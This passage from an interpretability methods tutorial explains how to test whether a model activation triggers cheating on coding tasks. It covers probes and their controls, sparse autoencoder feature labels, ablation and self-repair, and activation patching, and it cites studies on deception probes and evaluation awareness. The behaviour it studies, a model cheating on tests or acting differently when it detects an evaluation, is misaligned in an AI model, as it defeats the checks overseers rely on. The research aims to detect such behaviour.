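
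Selectivity can be a misleading measure of a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other checks suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe, not from the model's representations.

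The random labels also have to preserve any shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On the ranking score that *HACKTRACE* used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

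A probe that predicts cheating could use the obvious shortcut of identifying the coding task. A suitable control would assign each task one random label and use it for all of that task's rollouts.

### Recognising the prompt

Some probes succeed because the property of interest correlates with an obvious feature of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a model's activations indicate that its answer is correct. If such a test mixes easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events, nearly all the correct answers concern the earlier period, and the probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To counter this, the paper adds obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model often gets wrong. It also trains a second classifier on features of the question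 alone, such as its year, topic and length, and counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier.

On one set of 400 prompts in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that used only which words appeared in each prompt reached a nearly perfect ranking score of 0.993, compared with about 0.515 when the researchers shuffled the labels. A direction that scores highly on these prompts may therefore track little more than their wording.

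*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. The researchers rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training a new probe on pairs of prompts that varied format and context separately reduced this error to 7.2%, and the new probe also recognised all the casually worded tests. Paired training works against the shortcuts the researchers thought of, but others may remain.

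Rollouts of one scenario share most of their text, which gives a probe another shortcut. Suppose a model cheats in 90% of rollouts on one coding task and 10% on another. A probe that detects only which task a rollout comes from, and predicts cheating always on the first and never on the second, will be right 90% of the time on new rollouts of these two tasks. It would be useless on a third task. If the researcher assigns rollouts to training and test sets at random, both tasks will appear in both sets and the test won't reveal the problem. The researcher has to hold out whole scenarios, along with their paraphrases and close variants.

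*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used a probe to compare two kinds of case and found a difference of 0.085 when rollouts of the same problem could appear in both training and test data. The difference fell by more than half, to 0.037, when the test data included only problems absent from the training data.

Leakage between training and test data can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one text in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe gave the test text its near-copy's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. This error would have distorted any choice of layer based on the leaky scores.

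Testing a probe on held-out scenarios shows whether it works in new contexts. Comparing cheating and honest rollouts of the same task, as Jiang and colleagues did, shows whether it detects anything beyond the task. A study of cheating needs both tests because a probe can pass either one and fail the other. As with the six blackmail prompts, extra rollouts can't make up for having few held-out scenarios.

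### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, a language model from 2018. They randomized its weights, so it had learned nothing, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated significantly (at the usual 5% level) with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

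Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and its layers don't erase all the differences between these vectors. The probe can learn to associate traces of the vector for "awful" with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with random ones, and not just with guessing. The researcher records the probe's score on the trained network, randomises the weights B times, trains a new probe on each random network and computes

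p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can reach the 5% level.

This test used 100 random networks and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. In a third experiment, probes on a small model, Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

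The test measures what training has added to the information that a probe can read, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. A trained model may well act on word-level cues that a random network also carries, so a trigger claim can be true even if the probe supporting it fails the test. A failure means only that the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model learned to compute the property.

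### What a good probe result supports

A probe that beats text-only classifiers on whole held-out scenarios supports the claim that it detects the property, meaning that its reading separates cases with the property from cases without it in the contexts tested. *Structured but Silent* (2026) partly meets this standard. Its probes predicted three properties of the capability that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes were right on all three properties 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three classifiers that used only the text. Simple word cues are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' success.

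The range of test examples matters because one label can cover several different things. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes for deception also flagged honest responses. A single improved probe raised the ranking score by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they matched probes to types after seeing the results, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known beforehand. A probe that detects one type of deception may miss another, so its label should cover only the types it was tested on.

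For a trigger claim, a probe can establish at most an observed association between the activation A and the output O. If the probe reads only activations from before the output begins, a good result means that P(O | A) is higher than P(O | not A) in the tested contexts.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers use a probe to look for a direction that corresponds to a property they have already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of features whose meanings they have to work out. To do this, they usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where a feature is most active, and label the feature with what a person or another language model says those passages have in common.

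Collecting only rollouts in which the reading rises has the opposite limitation to collecting only rollouts that end in a cheat. In the earlier invented example, the "desperate" reading rose in 900 of 1,000 rollouts. An analyst who examined only those 900 would find 810 honest ones and could conclude that a rise is not sufficient for cheating. But the sample would omit the ten cheats without a rise, so it could not refute the claim that cheating requires one. The analyst also couldn't tell whether a rise makes cheating more likely, because that depends on the cheating rate among the missing rollouts.

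Looking only at the strongest activations also misses what a feature responds to at ordinary strengths. If a feature is active on 1% of a billion tokens, the top twenty passages contain only two in every million of its activations. Suppose those passages all show people begging for their lives, but at a third of that strength the feature responds to any deadline. The label "desperation" would then fit those passages but be wrong for a coding rollout in which the feature reaches a third of its maximum.

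To check a label, researchers can have a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active, then score the predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. The features still beat the paper's baselines, and the random passages may have understated their advantage, because a sparse feature is rarely active in any one passage. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weak evidence if only selected activating examples support it. They rate it as moderate evidence if it also predicts activity on unseen texts with and without the concept, and as stronger evidence if it holds up against counterexamples and texts that nearly fit the concept.

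Even a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. To score a feature's label, they marked tokens in a passage and had a language model judge from the label whether the marks were in the right places. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

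The features differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few specific tokens, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word *river*" can therefore be accurate and score highly even when the network has learned nothing. *SAEBench* (2025) likewise found only slightly higher label scores for a trained Pythia model than for a random one, although most tests based on known concepts clearly distinguished the two.

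### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a convincing label for a neuron can depend on which texts researchers search. They computed BERT's final-layer vectors for 624,712 sentences from four datasets and listed the sentences that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who searched only one of these datasets would have had a clear interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

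To find out how common this was, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences, each made up of either top sentences or sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. The top sentences for random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, showed patterns in 82% of cases. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

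Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. Some directions, however, did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. It did for between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

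These results come from an old model, and several researchers have recently defended neurons as interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that most neurons in current networks are understandable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report experiments on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison texts were random, which makes the task easier than telling apart passages on similar topics.

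They also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If that holds widely, labels based on strong activations miss less than the invented deadline example suggests. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on error and found that Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen experiment. Activations of ordinary strength therefore matter more in some models than in others. None of these measurements concern directions in the residual stream, such as "desperate".

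A label based on inputs may also miss what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. When they looked at neurons' contributions to the output, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A trigger claim is about an output, so a description of what the neuron contributes to the output is more relevant to it than a list of activating texts.

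### Testing features for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for texts that would show a feature's label to be wrong. Earlier studies had picked out "reasoning features" because they were more active in step-by-step solutions than in ordinary text. Such solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects those words would be selected too.

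The paper explains with a simple model why sparse autoencoders might favour such words. An activation consists of a fixed cue of size a and a varied part of size b spread over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder describes the activation with coefficients z, choosing them to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

where the columns of W are the k directions and λ penalises large coefficients. The best solution shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Let a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k − 1 = 100. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, so most of them vanish, and the varied part keeps only about 1%. Reasoning takes many forms while the stock words stay the same, so the stock words are more likely to end up as a feature.

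Ma and colleagues tested this idea on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text and found the tokens that activated each feature most. They then inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary text, sometimes with the words that usually precede them. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes small effects and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations covering the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects, meaning shifts of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

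For features that passed, the researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to suggest what each might be detecting and to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but activated the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features analysed this way met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

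These counterexamples refute the claim that any of the tested features tracks reasoning regardless of wording. They don't measure how often a feature activates without reasoning, or reasoning occurs without the feature, in ordinary text, because Gemini wrote the texts to make the labels fail and could stop after three successes of each kind. A feature that correctly classified 99% of natural passages could still fail this test. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread its representation of reasoning over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

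The same method could test the "desperate" label on coding transcripts. A researcher could insert phrases such as "extremely strict" into transcripts where the tests are easy to pass, and rewrite transcripts of repeated failure in neutral language. If the reading changed with the phrases but not with the failures, the direction would be tracking vocabulary, and a correlation with cheating would need an explanation other than desperation.

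## Ablation: removing an activation

A direction can predict cheating without influencing it. To test whether an activation is necessary for cheating, researchers ablate it, which means replacing it during the rollout with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. If the model still cheats, the activation was not necessary for cheating in that rollout.

Ablation can miss an activation that normally causes the output, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. It can also make an unrelated activation seem necessary, because removing it may damage the model in general.

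### Choosing the replacement

Let a(x) be the activation's value on input x, M(x) the model's normal output, and M(x, c) its output when an experimenter holds the activation at c. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several established methods with a new one, optimal ablation. It uses the constant that changes the output least on average:

a* = argmin over c of E[L(M(X, c), M(X))]

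L measures the difference between two outputs, and E averages over inputs X from a chosen set of prompts. Li and Janson initially set the constant to the activation's mean, then improve it by gradient descent.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. Suppose the activation a is 9, 10 or 11 on three equally common inputs, and the later layers compute (a − 10)². The normal outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Let L be the absolute difference, and let X′ be a second input drawn independently of X.

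| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example | New output | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99.33 |
| Mean | E[a(X′)] | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Resample | a(X′) | 9, 10 or 11 at random | 1, 0 or 1 | 0.44 |
| Optimal | a* | 9 (or 11) | 1 | 0.33 |

The activation determines whether the output is 0 or 1, but losing that information has an average effect of only 0.33. Nearly all of zero ablation's effect arises because the later layers receive a value far outside their usual range. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". All four methods delete the same information, so any effect beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing.

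They measured this by ablating the MLP blocks and attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, one at a time. Each attention module contains several heads, which move information between tokens separately. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. So on this task, most of the loss measured with the older methods came from spoofing.

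Two ablation methods can disagree about the direction of an effect. In the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, zeroing one attention head lowered a feature's activation by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%. The post attributes the disagreement to the use of zero, a value the head never produced in training. Ablating another head lowered a different feature's activation by about 30% under both methods, which is better evidence that the head influences the feature.

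A mean can be unnatural too. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, which no input produces. For a sparse autoencoder's features, zero is a reasonable replacement, since most of them are zero on any given token.

For a trigger claim, the set of prompts that supplies the replacement matters as much as the method. To ablate a direction v of length 1, a researcher can set the activation's strength along it to c and leave everything else unchanged:

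h′ = h + (c − v·h)·v

Suppose the "desperate" reading stays between 4.5 and 5.5 on impossible coding tasks and averages 1 on solvable ones. Mean ablation over the impossible tasks sets c to about 5, which barely changes the reading, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the direction has no influence. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because the constant that best preserves the model's usual behaviour on impossible tasks may well be high. Instead, c should come from matched solvable tasks, as in the test for mediation.

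### When other components compensate

The best-known example of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence by choosing between two names. Attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablated these heads in 2022, other heads that had contributed little copied the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these backup heads make the name movers look less important than they are.

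Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads move names in ordinary text even without ablation. The heads also moved names on the original task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Possibly both groups of heads respond to the same signal, and the name movers, which come earlier, remove it after copying the name.

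In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the model's preferred token without passing through any later layer. They also measured how much that score dropped when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated an attention layer with a large direct effect, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they called the Hydra effect.

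Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, might lead a network to develop such backups, but they can also arise without it, as they did in the model McGrath and colleagues studied. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect.

Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

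self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model makes up the difference, so self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, especially for later heads, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to so much that the correct token's score rose after the ablation. No fixed correction, such as multiplying every ablation effect by three, would therefore recover a head's contribution.

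Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before a model computes its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a quantity proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the remaining contributions are scaled up. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. When they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate, the correct token's score sometimes rose even though the head had been raising it.

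Self-repair can also come from cancellation. A head might add x to a token's score, and a later neuron might respond by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x. This correctly measures the head's net effect, which the direct effect of x overstates. With a backup head, however, the small effect of ablation hides the fact that the ablated head supplied the name in the normal run.

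Cancellation seems to be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposing vectors. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite vectors, averaged about −0.2. GPT-2, the model in the name-mover example, was one of the two exceptions. The researchers also found that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution, so removing that contribution should also remove part of the correction.

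An ablation test can miss an activation's contribution when many activations each contribute a little, just as it can when there is a backup. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating one of these neurons would often leave the answer intact, even if that neuron had helped to produce it.

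### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophical theories that define causes by counterfactuals face the same problem. On a simple version, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by the simple definition neither caused it to break. This case is called overdetermination. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Her rock plainly broke the bottle, although the bottle would have broken without it.

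Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption and expects single ablations to find the original component but miss the backup. This holds only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensated fully, ablating the original component would have no effect either, and single ablations would miss both.

When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so each one makes some measurable difference. Shone and Dunlap's finding is consistent with this, because many neurons may each add a little. But additive contributions can look redundant when a researcher measures only the final probability. Suppose two components each add 5 to a score that starts at −3, and the function σ from the previous section turns the score into the probability of a cheat. With both components present, the probability is σ(7),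 or 99.9%. Removing either one leaves σ(2), or 88%, and removing both leaves σ(−3), or 5%. Each component therefore looks minor when removed alone, although together they account for nearly all the cheating. Measuring the score directly would show that each contributes 5.

One remedy is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, yet these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search that finds one component, keeps it ablated, and then looks for the next. This works well for preemption, because removing the first component exposes its backup, but less well for overdetermination, where no single ablation has an effect large enough to start the search.

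Anyone who defends a trigger claim by blaming a failed ablation on a backup should name the backup and predict that removing it too will stop the output. Another check is to ablate the activation while holding all later components at their values from the normal run, so that they can't compensate. This works for the scores of a single token, but not over a long coding session. Once the model chooses a different token, the two runs contain different text, and the normal run no longer has matching values.

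### When removal does general damage

Any ablation that stops a model from writing Python will also stop it from writing shortcuts in Python. A fall in cheating is therefore weak evidence until the researcher knows what the model does instead. If it now writes that the tests are impossible, the ablation has changed something close to the behaviour of interest, but broken code would suggest general damage. If the ablation is specific to cheating, the model should also do about as well as before on solvable coding tasks and on tasks unrelated to coding.

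The researcher should also repeat the ablation with random directions or components as a control. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, then removed sets of 16 sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that strongly aligned with a truth probe, and to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was also sensitive, changed 13% of answers. Removing features that only aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model continued to answer "True" or "False" in every case.

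The random control is weaker than it looks because it matched the number of features removed but not how much their removal changed the activations. Most features are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 at random does almost nothing. A fairer control would use random directions that remove as much of the activation's length as the first set did, about 5.7%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference between the two probe-aligned sets also shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

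A valid answer also doesn't show that an ablation removed the intended concept. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the first set of features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more truthful. Tiwari and colleagues reasonably take the consistent direction as a sign that the features influence the answer, but features that only promote the word "True" would produce the same pattern. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", and varying which letter means true, could distinguish such features from ones that represent the intended concept.

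### Where probes and ablation disagree

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes for ablation. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what remained until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

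| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
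| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing the information about phrase starts did no harm. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase-start result is more convincing evidence that a model can contain information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at that point.

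The random control changes how to interpret some of the other rows. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, but it took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random dimensions lowered accuracy nearly as much. The 87-point drop is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests. For the coarser parts of speech, targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with only 4 or 5 for random removal.

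Removing directions for one property may also remove information about another. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the finer parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the procedure had removed more than intended.

The finding about phrases also has a narrow scope. BERT learned by predicting words hidden from its input, and when the researchers hid the words, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Earlier layers may also have already used the information before it was removed. Because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, later layers could still use the same information in another form.

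The mismatch between probes and ablation also appears in image networks. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of units in four image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet101. The units that probes ranked as important overlapped only weakly with those whose removal hurt performance. A unit's selectivity (how strongly it prefers one class of image) combined with its average activity predicted the damage better. A highly selective unit can contribute little if it is rarely or only weakly active.

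Tiwari and colleagues' results for Gemma fit this explanation. When they ranked features only by their alignment with the probe, removing the top 16 changed 6.1% of answers. When they also accounted for how active the features were, the figure was 17.6%. A probe can therefore help find candidates for ablation, provided the researcher also checks how much each one contributes on the prompts being tested.

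An ablation can appear harmless because the researcher measured the wrong output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit that responds to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing it barely changed overall accuracy but greatly impaired recognition of places with beds. Similarly, removing a direction that matters only for cheating may leave a model's average coding score unchanged.

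### Interpreting null and positive results

If the output still appears after an experimenter removes the activation, the activation was not causally necessary, provided the removal worked. It may not have worked, because later layers may rebuild what an earlier ablation removed. For example, if the experimenter lowers the "desperate" strength at one layer and one token, the messages about failed tests are still in the text, and later layers can recompute the activation from them. The experimenter should record the strength at later layers and tokens, and repeat the ablation wherever the activation returns.

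If researchers successfully remove a direction from the model's activations and the rate of cheating doesn't change, a backup mechanism may have taken over. The result also doesn't refute the claim that a stronger activation along that direction would increase cheating. Whatever the reason for the null result, it counts against a proposal to prevent cheating by suppressing that direction.

A positive result supports the claim that the behavior depends on the activation. Suppose suppressing the "desperate" direction lowers the cheating rate from 30% to 5%, equally large changes along random directions leave it near 30%, and the model still solves ordinary tasks as well as before. Then the activation contributes to cheating on the tested tasks.

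An output can depend on an activation that doesn't trigger it. A match needs oxygen to light, but oxygen also surrounds every unlit match. An activation that represents the time limit in a coding task could be necessary for the model to take a shortcut, yet be just as strong in every rollout where the model solves the task honestly. To show that an activation triggers the output, a researcher has to add it to a run where it would otherwise be absent.

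## Activation patching: swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching tests whether an activation can trigger an output in a run that would otherwise not produce it. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Unlike a zero or an average, the copied value is one the model produced on a real text.

### The procedure on one sentence

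The best-studied example is the indirect-object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues analysed in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's score (or logit) minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

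Patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered sentence with the same number of tokens, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored value from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual.

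The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is always the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The effect is then (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3, so the head restores 30% of the difference, although the model still prefers "John". An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A negative effect means that it pushed the model further towards "John".

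No single token shows whether a model cheated in a coding session. A researcher could instead patch at a fixed point before the response begins, sample a few hundred continuations and measure the share that cheat. Suppose the model cheats in 30% of continuations on an impossible task, 2% on a matched solvable one and 9% on the solvable one after the patch. The effect is then (9 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 0.25, or a quarter of the difference between the two tasks.

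Wang and colleagues mainly used a finer version called path patching, in which the copied activation reaches only a chosen later component. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they interpreted as following a three-step rule: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. The 26 heads also include the backup heads described in the previous section.

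### Denoising and noising

Denoising means copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising means copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Let x be the prompt that produces the output O and x′ the one that doesn't. Noising measures P(O | x, do(A = A(x′))), which is the left-hand side of the mediation equation in the first section. Denoising measures P(O | x′, do(A = A(x))). Denoising tests the claim that A triggers O more directly, because it puts the activation from x into a run that otherwise wouldn't produce O.

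The two tests can disagree. Suppose the output depends on components A and B, which are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Patch | Output requires A and B | Output requires A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising A alone | Output stays absent, so A is not sufficient | Output returns |
| Noising A alone | Output disappears | Output remains, so A is not necessary |

Denoising one component at a time misses both A and B when the output needs both (the "and" case), and noising one at a time misses both when either is enough (the "or" case). Backup heads resemble the "or" case. If A and B are the only differences between the runs, noising A and denoising B create the same state, with A off and B on. One experiment can therefore show both that A isn't necessary and that B is sufficient.

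A null result from denoising also depends on what else the corrupted prompt lacks. A model might cheat only when it represents both that the tests are impossible and that a shortcut exists. Copying the first representation into a run on a solvable task without a shortcut would then change nothing. That result would refute the claims that the activation is sufficient everywhere and that it makes cheating more likely on this task. The activation might still make cheating more likely on solvable tasks that offer a shortcut, which the researcher can test with a second corrupted prompt.

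A successful denoising result may be weak evidence of where the output originates. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Patching in only the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already reflects both words, including the information the head copied. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer restores the clean output in any model. Similarly, an activation taken from tokens where a model is already planning a shortcut might make another run cheat merely because it carries the plan.

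### Corruption and metric

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces a key word with a similar one, as in the example above. The other adds Gaussian noise to the word's vector, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. They also compared two measures of a patch's effect, the logit difference and the probability of the correct name. They corrupted the second occurrence of the subject's name in 500 sentences, denoised each head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

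| Heads in the published circuit | Replacement, probability | Noise, probability | Replacement, logit difference | Noise, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
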